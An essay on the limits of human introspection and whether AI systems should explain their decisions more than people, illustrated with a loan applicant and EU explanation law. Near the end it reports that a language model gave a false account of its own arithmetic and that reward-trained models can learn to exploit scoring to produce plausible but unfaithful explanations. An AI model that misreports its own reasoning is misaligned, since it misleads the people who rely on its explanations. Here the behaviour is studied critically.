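Nisbett and Wilson accept that people are sometimes right about their own reasons. A man knows why he dislikes a stranger who has just punched him. Earlier studies also found that clinical psychologists and stockbrokers could say with some accuracy how much weight they gave each indicator when judging a patient or a share. Nisbett and Wilson attribute this to training. Professionals learn how much each indicator ought to count, so they could probably have stated the weights before seeing any cases.

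### Defending the wrong photograph

Comparing groups cannot show which individuals explained themselves wrongly. Going by the figures for the word pairs, about half of the students who gave the target word would have given it anyway, so a student who said that his mother used Tide may well have been right. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to identify individuals whose explanations are wrong.

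An experimenter held up photographs of two women, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then laid the photographs face down, slid the chosen one across the table and asked for the reasons. Each of the 120 participants saw 15 pairs. In three of these pairs, the experimenter used a hidden card to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected.

Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13 per cent. Including swaps they mentioned only in an interview afterwards, the figure was no more than 26 per cent. Detection did not depend on how similar the two faces were. Participants who could look for as long as they liked did somewhat better, but most of them still missed most of the swaps. According to the British Psychological Society, Johansson said the interviews ruled out the possibility that people had noticed but been afraid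 to say so.

Participants who missed a swap explained why they had preferred the face in front of them. Three raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found that these did not differ from the others in emotion, detail or confidence. Some participants cited a feature that only the wrong face had. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might say they liked dark hair. That feature could not have caused the choice, so the participant must have invented the explanation, even if they sincerely believed it. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had really chosen, such as praising the woman's smile when the woman in the photograph they were shown looked solemn, so some trace of the original reason had survived.

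Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, call the effect *choice blindness*. They present it as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which they thought was often cited but not being pursued. The experiment shows that people can give fluent, sincere reasons for a choice they did not make. It is weaker evidence about ordinary explanations, because the experimenter misled participants about which face they had chosen. A participant may have known exactly why she preferred the first face when she pointed to it, then forgotten the reason a few seconds later while holding a photo of a different one. Many of the explanations were also so general that they would have fitted either woman.

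### An explanation from half a brain

Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied a patient known as P.S. who had had this operation. They showed a chicken's claw to the left half of his brain, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to the right half, then asked him to pick out related pictures. His right hand, which the left half controlled, pointed to a chicken, and his left hand pointed to a shovel. When they asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

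The shovel went with the snow, but the left half of the patient's brain, which was speaking, had not seen the snow. Gazzaniga came to believe that the left half of everyone's brain contains an "interpreter" that makes up explanations for actions whose causes it cannot observe.

It is doubtful that findings from P.S. apply to everyone. Few patients have taken part in such experiments, and all had a history of serious epilepsy. In an intact brain, information about the snow could have reached the half that controls speech. The case therefore shows what a person may do when they have no access to the cause of their action, but not how often other people lack that access.

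Later work has also cast doubt on the idea that the two halves of a split brain share no information. In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues reported on two patients who could indicate where an object had appeared, in words or with either hand, whichever half of the brain had received the image. The patients still could not compare two objects shown to different halves. Researchers therefore cannot simply assume what the speaking half of a patient's brain knows, although these results do not explain away the remark about the chicken shed.

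### Were the questions fair?

Nisbett and Wilson mention several weaknesses in their experiments. Shoppers may have denied that position mattered because they did not want to look foolish. The researchers also tried to choose situations in which people would be wrong, but they largely failed because most of the influences they expected had no effect.

Critics soon replied that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that some of the studies used unsuitable statistical tests. When the critics reanalysed the job-applicant study, they found clear evidence that readers had access to their own mental processes. A correlation based on only five factors is also very imprecise. A correlation of 0.8 or stronger, in either direction, would arise by chance about one time in ten, so the low correlations for likeability, sympathy and flexibility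 are weak evidence that readers knew nothing.

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in the 1980s that the reliability of a report depends on what researchers ask and when. People can usually report what they are attending to at the time, for instance by thinking aloud as they solve a problem. Someone who adds 36 and 59 on paper and mutters "fifteen, carry the one" is reporting a step as it happens. Reports become much less reliable when an interviewer asks afterwards about a cause the person never attended to, because the person then has to infer the answer. The shoppers had to do this when the interviewers asked them about the order of the stockings.

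Part of this dispute is about what counts as a process. Nisbett and Wilson describe an acquaintance who insisted he knew how he had just remembered his mother's maiden name. He said he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. They reply that the uncle's name was only an intermediate result, and that he still could not say how it had come to mind. They are right, but people often want only a sequence of intermediate results from an explanation. A patient who learns that the physician saw the troponin result and then thought of a heart attack does not usually need to know how the physician's memory connected the two.

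*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a similar objection to the usual reading of the stocking experiment, arguing that researchers have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself. On this view, a shopper could accurately describe comparing the pairs one by one without knowing that their order had affected the result. The distinction defends introspection well, but it does little for someone who wants to know about the hidden cause. A patient who suspects that he waited longer because he was the last one on the physician's shift will not learn much about that from an accurate account of how she read his ECG.

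### How people chose a home

In the most thorough recent test, Morris, Carlson and colleagues asked people about factors they knew they were weighing (*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, 2025). Each participant made 100 choices, each between two homes to rent. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, participants reported how much weight they had given each attribute.

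To check these reports, the researchers estimated the weights from the choices. In the simplest model, a person gives each home the value

$$V=\sum_{k=1}^{9}w_kx_k$$

where $x_k$ is the home's score on attribute $k$, from 0 to 1, and $w_k$ is the weight the person gives to that attribute. Suppose someone cares only about size, with a weight of 0.75, and the kitchen, with a weight of 0.20. A home that scores 0.5 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen is worth 0.415 to her, and one that scores 0.3 and 0.9 is worth 0.405, so she picks the first. If the kitchen had a weight of 0.25, the values would be 0.425 and 0.450, and she would pick the second. Each choice therefore rules out some combinations of weights, and a hundred choices narrow them down considerably.

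Only about 40 per cent of participants chose in this way. The others took shortcuts, such as basing their choice on a single attribute, and the researchers fitted models of those shortcuts too. Older studies had assumed that everyone did the full calculation, which probably made some people's accurate explanations look wrong.

The average correlation between the weights people reported and the weights their choices revealed was 0.80 in one study of choices between homes and 0.86 in another. It was 0.57 when people chose between real films, knowing they would have to watch the trailer for one of their choices. About half of the participants in the home studies relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but leaving them out lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82.

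Morris and colleagues then applied Nisbett and Wilson's own test. They showed each of a new group of observers all the choices that one participant had made, and paid the observers for guessing that person's weights accurately. The observers did fairly well, but not as well as the people who had made the choices:

| What people judged or chose | Correlation for the people themselves | Correlation for observers |
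|---|---|---|
| A job applicant's intelligence (Nisbett and Bellows) | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| How much they liked the applicant (Nisbett and Bellows) | −0.31 | About the same |
| Homes to rent (Morris and colleagues) | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Films (Morris and colleagues) | 0.57 | 0.32 |

The job applicant rows compare group averages across five factors, while the home and film rows average individual people's correlations across nine attributes, so the sizes are not comparable between the two studies. The important result is the gap between the people who made the choices and the observers. Shared theories cannot explain it, because the observers had those theories too, as well as a complete record of the choices.

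People could still have an advantage without observing their own decisions. For example, a participant might know from past experience that she hates small homes. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers who resembled a participant in background did not guess better. They accept that these checks are not conclusive.

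The results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the home study to 147 decision scientists, whose predictions of the correlation averaged 0.44. Only three predicted one as high as 0.80. The specialists were right to expect less accuracy about how people combined the attributes. Only 35 to 47 per cent of participants correctly identified which shortcuts they had used, though this was still above the roughly 17 per cent expected from guessing.

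### Decisions people can and cannot explain

The conditions in the home study made it easier for participants to explain their choices. The attributes were laid out in a table, the researchers had told participants to pay attention to how they chose, and the questions came soon afterwards. A physician who decides about chest pain from an ECG, a troponin result and the patient's age is in a similar position, and she can probably say roughly how much each finding counted. It also helps that she has learned explicit rules for weighing them. But none of these experiments tested decisions about patients, and a real consultation involves a good deal of information that wouldn't be listed in a table.

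People are much worse at reporting influences they would not think of as reasons. Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when others are present. They asked participants about this in every way they could think of, but the participants kept insisting that the other people had made no difference.

Sometimes people notice the right factors but reverse cause and effect. Nisbett and Wilson showed students an interview with a teacher who had a foreign accent and behaved either warmly or coldly. Most students who saw the cold version found his accent irritating and said it had made them like him less. But most who saw the warm version found the same accent attractive, so his manner must have affected how they heard it. Similarly, a physician who disliked a rude patient might sincerely report that the patient's symptoms had seemed unconvincing.

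Listeners have few ways to tell a good explanation from a bad one. In the photograph experiment, people sounded equally confident whether or not their explanations could be true. Morris and colleagues found that accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and that people who rated themselves as more insightful were not reliably more accurate. It is therefore safer to judge an explanation by the kind of influence it concerns than by how sure the speaker seems. The physician's account of how she weighed the troponin deserves a fair amount of trust, but her assurance that the patient's accent played no part deserves very little. Comparing her decisions across many patients would be a better way to find out whether the accent mattered.

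### What giving a reason does

People do not give reasons only to describe what caused their behaviour. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) draws on philosophical work about *mindshaping*, the idea that people who attribute beliefs or reasons to themselves often commit themselves to thinking and acting accordingly, which makes them easier for others to predict.

If the physician says that she fast-tracked a patient because his troponin was raised, her colleagues can hold her to that reason. When another patient with raised troponin is left waiting, a nurse can ask what is different about him. The physician then has to point to a relevant difference, change her decision or withdraw the reason. Even if troponin had little to do with her first decision, citing it may lead her to give it more weight later, which would make her explanation more accurate for later patients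 than it was for the first.

The same mechanism can entrench a mistake. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found in *The right face at the wrong place* that people confidently rejected an option they wanted when they had reached it through the wrong movement, and that this changed their later preferences. Even false beliefs about their own choices can therefore affect what people later prefer. Someone who defends a photograph she never chose might come to like that face, or that kind of face, more.

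A commitment is also about the future, so it does not help a patient who wants to know whether his accent affected a decision his physician has already made. Peters claims only that giving reasons often regulates later behaviour, and people do sometimes give a reason and then ignore it. Researchers could measure the effect of giving reasons by asking a random half of a group of physicians to explain their decisions, then comparing how consistently the two halves treat similar patients afterwards.

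## Whether machines should have to explain more than people do

People are often wrong about what influenced their decisions, and they can give sincere reasons for choices they never made. Banks, hospitals and courts rely on their explanations anyway. Some philosophers conclude that nobody should demand more from a machine, while others accept these findings about people but reject that conclusion.

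### Two refusals of one loan

In a hypothetical case, Dana asks a bank for a £10,000 loan. She earns £32,000 a year, spends 45 per cent of it on existing debts and started her job four months ago. A loan officer reads her file, talks to her for ten minutes and turns her down. When she asks why, he says her repayments are too high for her income. She tries another bank, where a language model reads the same file and a covering letter. It turns her down too and gives the same reason.

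Both refusals could have another cause. Dana came to the interview straight from a night shift, in crumpled clothes. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* quotes a researcher who thinks that a well-groomed young applicant has a better chance with a human credit checker than a dishevelled one. Dana learned English as an adult, and the small grammatical slips in her letter may have counted against her with the model. She could not learn of either influence from the reason she was given.

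### The double-standard argument

John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan, who wrote that paper in 2019, suspect that people expect too much of machines because they overestimate each other. Their argument comes to this:

1. Much of what goes on behind a human decision is hidden, even from the person who makes it.
2. People accept human decisions anyway, provided the decider can offer good reasons.
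3. Machines can offer reasons of the same kind.
4. So anyone who also demands to see a machine's inner workings is applying a double standard.

Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation, but they object to demands for a particular kind. In 2018, for example, a House of Lords committee thought it unacceptable to use AI with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system could give a "full and satisfactory explanation", even if this requirement delayed the use of neural networks. No loan officer could meet that requirement if it meant describing what happened in his brain.

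They use a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett to say what explanations people can reasonably ask for. Dennett described three ways to explain what something does: by its physics and chemistry (the *physical stance*), by how its parts work together (the *design stance*), or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals (the *intentional stance*). If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving for a house, those reasons are a complete answer for her friends, and a better one than a catalogue of her brain states.

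Zerilli and colleagues want explanations of machines to work at the same level. They take four styles from a review by Reuben Binns and others, whose examples concern car insurance. For Dana's loan, they might look like this:

| Style | Example |
|---|---|
| Influence of each input | Repayments (−−−), time in job (−−), income (+) |
| Comparison with a group | 12 per cent of applicants with similar repayments got a loan |
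| A similar case | An earlier borrower with a similar income and similar debts missed three payments |
| What would change the result | With repayments below 35 per cent of income, you would have got the loan |

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks Dana needs the model's parameters, because a score for each of several billion numbers would not help her decide whether to reapply. But the claim that machines can offer reasons "of the same kind" could mean that their reasons have the same form as a person's, or that they are as reliable a guide to the decision. The argument requires both, and the paper discusses form much more than reliability.

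The last style of explanation in the table is also easier to check for a model than for a person. The bank can lower the repayments in the file and run the model again, while the officer can only predict what he would have done.

Zerilli and colleagues allow some exceptions. They think standards should rise with the stakes, whether a person or a machine decides, so an official who can send an army to war should face more scrutiny than a program that ranks web pages. They also write that stricter rules for machines would probably be justified if machines became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, to get the best out of them. They knew of nobody who had argued that machines could be more transparent than people.

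### Do people overrate how well they understand the officer?

If Zerilli and colleagues are right about the source of the double standard, people should overestimate how well they understand human decision-makers. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, tested this with a method from earlier research on how well people understand everyday devices. After trying to explain how a zip fastener works, people usually rate their understanding of it lower than they did before.

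About 400 people recruited online took part in each of three experiments. Half of them read about a human decider and half about an algorithm. They rated how well they understood the decision process, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Some gave the rating before trying to explain the process in detail, and others gave it afterwards:

| Decision | Human, before explaining | Human, after | Algorithm, before | Algorithm, after |
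|---|---|---|---|---|
| A judge's or program's estimate of the risk that a prisoner will reoffend | 5.35 | 3.22 | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Evaluation of a job applicant's video interview | 5.92 | 3.74 | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Diagnosis from an MRI scan | 4.69 | 2.94 | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Before explaining, people rated their understanding of the human 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than their understanding of the algorithm, a gap of about one standard deviation. In the parole experiment, ratings fell by 2.13 points after people tried to explain a judge and by 0.93 after they tried to explain an algorithm. The difference between those drops is the evidence that the illusion is stronger for people. It was statistically clear in all three experiments but modest, with an effect size (partial eta squared) of 0.02 to 0.03, which means it accounted for 2 or 3 per cent of the variation in ratings that the other factors left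 unexplained. After trying to explain both, people still claimed to understand recruiters 0.8 points better than the algorithm, so the illusion did not account for the whole gap in that case.

Bonezzi and colleagues think people imagine how they would make the decision themselves, then assume that another person does it the same way. In a second study, they told some of 400 participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge whether a prisoner will reoffend, and others that it is very difficult. In the first group, trying to explain lowered ratings by 1.38 points for a judge and 0.72 for an algorithm, a difference of 0.38 standard deviations. In the second group, the drop was no larger for the judge than for the algorithm. People's ratings of their own understanding also correlated more strongly with their ratings for the judge (0.76) than with those for the algorithm (0.48).

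In a third study, also with 400 people, some participants first wrote about what made them different from a radiologist. This reduced the drop for the radiologist from 1.06 points to 0.36. Writing about how they differed from an algorithm did not clearly change the drop for the algorithm.

These experiments measure how well people feel they understand a decision-maker, not how well they can predict one. A participant who cannot explain how a judge weighs a criminal record may still reliably predict which prisoners the judge will release. If people predict judges better than they predict algorithms, some of their extra confidence is justified. The participants also had no information about how any particular judge or program worked, whereas people outside an experiment sometimes do.

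Dana probably finds the officer's refusal easier to understand because she can picture herself refusing someone with large debts. She may be less likely to picture herself refusing someone over crumpled clothes. If so, the experiments are as much a reason to ask more of the officer as to ask less of the model.

Bonezzi and colleagues lean towards asking less of algorithms, warning that high standards of transparency may harm society if they hold back opaque algorithms that are more accurate than people. In *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms*, an article for the British Psychological Society, Young (2022) replies that this depends on whether the algorithms are more accurate, which someone has to establish separately for hiring, healthcare and punishment. She is right, and the same applies to loans.

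### Looking inside because it is possible

In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) argue that algorithms should be more transparent than people in two kinds of situation. One is when the design has a fault. Their example is Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX 8 that crashed and killed 189 people. Its software relied heavily on a single sensor to measure the plane's angle. When the sensor sent a wrong reading, the software pushed the nose down.

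An explanation from the intentional stance, which treats a system as if it had beliefs and goals, is that the software "believed" the aircraft's nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. That describes the crash correctly but doesn't help an engineer find what to repair. The useful explanation is that one broken sensor was enough to bring the aircraft down.

Zerilli and colleagues could answer that crash investigators look past people's stated reasons too. If a pilot had made the mistake, investigators would ask how long he had slept and whether he had been drinking. Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that such explanations matter for people. When a neurological disorder makes a patient swear at strangers, nobody explains it by his beliefs and desires. The difference they see is that engineers can inspect and change a program's design, which is far less feasible with a brain. They also hold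 people responsible for how they build machines in a way that they are not responsible for one another's brains. In a footnote, they add that people, unlike machines, have a right to privacy that limits how far anyone may look inside them.

This is the most convincing reply to the double-standard argument, because it works even if people are just as opaque as machines. It applies the same rule to both, that a decision-maker should be as transparent as is reasonably practical. Zerilli and colleagues seem to accept something close to this rule. It requires more of machines only because some kinds of transparency are easier to achieve with them.

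Princeton CITP's *Algorithms can be more accountable than people* gives a simple example. If someone suspects that an algorithm treated an applicant unfairly because she belongs to a particular group, they can change only the entry for that group and run the algorithm again. A person who made the same decision might lie about it or sincerely believe he had been fair.

Suppose Dana's second bank runs its model 200 times on her original file, and it refuses her 140 times. The bank then corrects the grammar in her letter, changes nothing else, and gets 110 refusals in another 200 runs. The refusal rate has fallen from 70 to 55 per cent, a drop of about three standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance. The bank now knows that the grammatical mistakes mattered, without having examined the model's neurons. Nobody can run this test on the officer, because he cannot forget that he has met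 Dana. The first bank could send similar applicants in different clothes to many officers, but it would learn about its officers in general and not about Dana's refusal.

Small effects are harder to find. At a refusal rate of 70 per cent, it takes about 17,000 runs of each version for a difference of one percentage point to reach two standard errors. A commenter on the Princeton post also points out that a model may infer someone's group from a combination of other entries, so there may be no single entry to change.

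Günther and Kasirzadeh's other situation involves what they call a *proper black box*, a system whose grounds for a decision nobody can put into words. They imagine an image classifier that looks for dogs, and in which a decisive internal quantity is

$$x_1^{7}\cdot\frac{1}{x_2^{3}}\cdot x_4\cdot\sqrt[3]{x_5}$$

where each $x$ is the colour value of a pixel. No belief about dogs corresponds to this quantity. Dennett also requires an intentional explanation to predict what the system will do, and here, they argue, none could do so reliably. The only explanation left is one that describes the design.

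Nobody knows how often this happens. Cammarata would say that most such quantities have a meaning researchers have not yet found. If some have none, Günther and Kasirzadeh are too hopeful when they write that people can still explain a proper black box at the level of its design, because nobody can yet describe the procedure a large language model has learned. If the model refused Dana because of a pattern in her letter that nobody has a name for, a higher standard of explanation would give the bank a reason not to use the model for loans, but it would not produce an explanation.

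### Reasons that bind the person who gives them

People often feel committed to a reason once they have given it, and Peters uses this to argue against the claim that people and machines are equally opaque. In the systems he discusses, one program makes the decision and a separate program explains it. LIME, a well-known explainer, changes the input slightly many times, records the system's decisions, and fits a simple weighted sum that approximates those decisions for similar inputs. For a medical system it might produce "sneeze, headache, no fatigue, so flu". That explanation does not affect the system that made the diagnosis.

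Peters gives the example of a system that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. It relies on ethnicity, but ethnicity correlates with age in the records, so the explainer reports that age was decisive. That explanation stays wrong until a programmer corrects it. Like the physician who cites troponin, a parole officer who gave the same false explanation might start to act on it and judge prisoners by age.

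There is some evidence for this. In a 2018 experiment by Thomas Strandberg and colleagues, participants rated a political statement and then received false feedback about their own answer. Many did not notice and defended a view they had not expressed. Their attitudes moved toward that view, and the change was still present a week later, especially among those who had given reasons. But these participants were giving opinions about policy, which is different from an official applying a rule to one person after another. Peters knew of no study that had compared how well human and machine explanations predict later decisions.

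Peters also argues that hidden processes can have respectable origins. An experienced officer may feel uneasy about Dana's repayments before thinking about them, because he once learned to check repayments and now does so automatically. He can no longer say where the feeling comes from, but it began with a reason. Peters accepts that people absorb prejudices in the same way.

The officer's commitment matters to Dana if she comes back. Suppose she pays off enough debt to bring her repayments down to 30 per cent and applies again. The officer has told her what was wrong, so he will have to explain a second refusal to her and perhaps to his manager. Even if he really refused her the first time because of her clothes, his stated reason now works in her favour. At the other bank, if grammar was the real cause, she could spend a year paying off debt and the model could refuse her again.

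People trust explanations partly because those who give them usually try to act consistently with them. Peters warns that people also trust a machine whose explanations sound human, even though it makes no such effort.

### Familiar and unfamiliar opacity

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, the philosopher Scott Hill argues that a level of transparency good enough for people need not be good enough for machines, even granting that machines are as transparent as people. He thinks people can accept the hidden part of human decisions because it is stable, much the same in everyone, and fairly safe. The hidden processes in AI systems vary with the systems' data, design and goals, and they change quickly.

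His most dramatic example comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who warns that an AI system might pursue a harmless-sounding goal by converting the universe into paper clips. No person would do that, however opaque their reasoning. In this scenario, a machine that could give plausible reasons for its actions would be more worrying, because those reasons would hide the process that produced them.

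Hill also gives the example of discrimination, so his argument does not depend on the paper clips. People will go on being racist in ways that others have learned to recognise, whereas an AI system could invent new ways and hide them better. A bank already knows that its officers may react to clothes, accent or skin colour, and can train and supervise them accordingly, but it may not think to check whether the model reacts to the number of commas in a letter.

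"Safe" is a generous word for human opacity, given how long hidden prejudice has kept people from getting credit. Familiarity with a bias protects Dana only if the bank does something about it. Nor are machines always the more varied deciders. A bank that uses one model in all its branches has one set of quirks to test for, and a bank with 500 officers has 500. (The model's mistakes reach every applicant, though. Zerilli and colleagues reply to this worry that greater impact calls for greater scrutiny of any decider, human or not.)

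Hill is right that two decision-makers can reveal equally little and still differ in how dangerous the hidden part is, which the double-standard argument overlooks. But transparency is only one way to find out how dangerous it is. Hill himself says the difference might disappear if people had observed a single kind of opaque AI for a long time and found it as predictable as themselves, so on his view a long enough record could replace an explanation.

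### A tested record, or a simpler model

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) argues that when medical knowledge of causes is incomplete, it can matter more that a method gives accurate, tested results than that it can explain them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Critics want a system to justify its findings by the causes and principles that the field recognises, as designers of older expert systems tried to do. In an earlier essay, *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, London argued that professionals routinely overestimate their own skill at diagnosis and prediction and undervalue statistical methods.

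This supports Zerilli and colleagues' conclusion but weakens their reason for it. If trust should rest on a good record, a plausible reason from a person or a machine adds little.

Loan decisions are harder to test than diagnoses. Suppose the model approves 800 of 1,000 applicants and 32 of them fail to repay. The bank knows that 4 per cent of the approved loans went bad, but not how many of the 200 people it refused, including Dana, would have repaid. To find out, it would have to lend to a random sample of them and accept the losses. A model with an excellent overall record could still wrongly refuse most people who write English as Dana does, if there are few of them. London's argument is therefore stronger where the correct answer eventually becomes known in every case, and where the person affected mainly wants that answer, whereas Dana also wants to know whether she has grounds for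 complaint.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin takes the opposite view in a 2019 paper that Peters quotes. She argues that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can understand without a separate explanation. An explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly would equal the model, she reasons, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must be wrong about some cases, and the person who receives it cannot tell which.

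An interpretable model for loans might be a points rule:

$$s=1\,(\text{income over £30,000})-2\,(\text{repayments over 40\%})-1\,(\text{under six months in job})$$

The items count as they do in the clinic's chest-pain rule, and the bank lends if the score is 0 or more. Dana scores 1 − 2 − 1 = −2 and gets no loan. If she cuts her repayments to 30 per cent, she scores 1 − 1 = 0 and gets one. She can check the arithmetic herself and see that her clothes and grammar don't affect the score.

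People usually object that simple models are less accurate. Zerilli and colleagues cite evidence that deep networks tend to outperform more traditional methods, while Rudin does not think interpretable models are always less accurate. The difference depends on the task. For a loan file with a dozen numbers in it, a bank that wants to use a language model should have the burden of proof. A points rule cannot read bank statements or letters, but a language model could extract the income and repayments from them and leave the decision to the rule. Dana could then correct a misread figure. An officer could apply the same rule, and there would be no double standard, because both banks could show exactly how they reached the decision.

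### Machines that can talk

Most of these arguments are about systems that output a score or a label. Zerilli and colleagues had in mind programs that predict reoffending or set insurance prices. Günther and Kasirzadeh discuss flight software and an image classifier. Peters published his paper in September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT. None of these papers tests its argument on a language model. Hill's argument applies easily to language models because it concerns what a system might do, not the form of its output. Rudin's does too, because a language model's account of its own decision is also simpler than the model.

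The double-standard argument has changed the most since 2019, when its weakest point seemed to be whether machines could offer human-style reasons at all. Language models now give such reasons on any subject and can answer follow-up questions about them, but the reasons can be false. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, said it added numbers the way schools teach, when it had used a different method. A human-sounding reason is therefore no longer much evidence that a system can explain itself.

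In 1978, Ellen Langer and colleagues found that people were more willing to let someone jump the queue for a photocopier if the person added "because I have to make copies". This was no reason to go first, since everyone in the queue had to make copies. Zerilli and colleagues themselves cite the result to argue that committees of people do not guarantee good justifications. The same worry applies more strongly to a machine that can give a fluent reason for every refusal.

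Critics had also said that machines need stricter standards because nobody can punish them. Zerilli and colleagues replied that punishment exists to counteract bad incentives, which machines don't have. This reply fits classifiers better than chatbots. Developers now train many language models by rewarding answers that score well, and these models can learn to exploit flaws in the scoring. If the scores favour explanations that sound reasonable, training may produce them regardless of what caused the decision.

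Peters's argument applies in part to language models. The same network produces both the decision and the explanation, and the explanation stays in the conversation, where it can influence later answers. If the model has written that Dana's repayments were too high, it may well treat the next file in that conversation consistently. A new conversation starts without the explanation, and giving it has not changed the model's parameters. The bank could add the reason to the instructions that the model receives with every file. The commitment would then be the bank's, and Dana could hold the bank to it.

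Dennett's own condition, that an intentional explanation has to predict behaviour, suggests a way to repair the double-standard argument. A reason that fails to predict is not an explanation of this kind, however human it sounds. The bank can test the model's stated reason by varying only the repayments in a hundred files and only the grammar in another hundred. If refusals change with the grammar, the stated reason fails. The same standard applies to the officer, but to check him the bank has to compare his past decisions on people with similar finances, and there may be too few of them. The model faces more tests than the officer because they are easier to run, and Dana benefits from them only if the bank runs them or lets someone else do it.

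## What the law requires of automated and human decision-makers

Whether a bank has to explain a loan refusal depends on where the applicant lives and sometimes on whether the decision was automated. In the United States, lenders must give applicants the main reasons for a refusal, whether a loan officer or a model made it. In the EU, the strongest right to an explanation applies only when no person is involved in the decision. In court, judges usually have to explain their decisions, but juries in many countries give no reasons.

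### Decisions made by machines alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. For contracts and consent, the organisation must at least let the person get a human to intervene, put their point of view and contest the decision.

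Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to the information they need to do this. If they ask, the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use their data, must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". Legal scholars argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, until a court ruling in February 2025, in a dispute over a phone contract, settled the question.

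### Ten euros a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the EU, an Austrian phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her indicated very good credit standing, so it could not explain the refusal.

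The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to tell CK more. The agency objected that this would reveal a trade secret, but a federal court ruled against it in 2019. The City of Vienna was responsible for enforcing the ruling but declined, saying the agency had already done enough, although the agency had provided nothing new. CK then went to court again.

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought the agency should disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert thought the agency should also provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether EU law required this much disclosure.

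The Court of Justice of the EU held that CK has a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must allow her to understand which of her personal data the agency used. The agency must explain the calculation even if it is complex.

A complex formula or a detailed description of every step cannot alone meet this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The right exists so that people can contest automated decisions, and CK could not contest a decision whose reasons she did not understand. A language model's weights would fail the standard for the same reason, even though they describe its computation completely.

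The Court suggested that, for a profile like CK's, the Vienna court could instead accept an explanation of how far a change in her personal data would have led to a different result. Suppose the agency's formula required 50 points and gave her 47, but would have given her 53 if she had lived in another district. If the agency told her this, she would know that her address had made the difference, and she could argue that it was a poor reason to refuse her a phone.

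The Vienna court had also worried that companies could give false explanations. The Court of Justice required the agency to explain the difference between the score it had sent CK and the result of the actual profiling, but did not give her a right to see other people's scores to check hers. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court ruled that the GDPR does not allow a law like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

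The judgment therefore requires the explanation to be true, but when trade secrets are involved, an official may be the only outsider who can check it.

### When a person takes part in the decision

*If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems* (Smith, 2025) points out that Article 22 covers only decisions that are solely automated and have significant effects. If a loan officer reads a model's recommendation and then genuinely decides for himself, the article does not apply. The Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. This is why a credit agency could owe CK an explanation for a phone operator's refusal.

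Smith also argues that explaining individual decisions can fail to address the larger problem, because an explanation of why an algorithm refused someone a benefit may not reveal biased data or the commercial interests of the company that built the system. This is a fair criticism of relying on explanations alone. For example, CK could learn that her address counted against her without learning that it counted against most people from her country.

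The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, adds a right that does not depend on full automation. Article 86 of the EU Act applies when four conditions hold:

- An organisation makes a decision on the basis of the output of an AI system.
- The system is a high-risk one listed in Annex III of the Act, other than those for critical infrastructure.
- The decision has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.
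- The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The organisation that used the system then has to explain the system's role in the procedure and the "main elements of the decision taken". The article does not expressly require it to explain how the system arrived at its output. Annex III covers most systems that assess creditworthiness, as well as systems for emergency patient triage, so the article could apply to Dana's bank and to a hospital that uses a model to decide which chest-pain patients to see first. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

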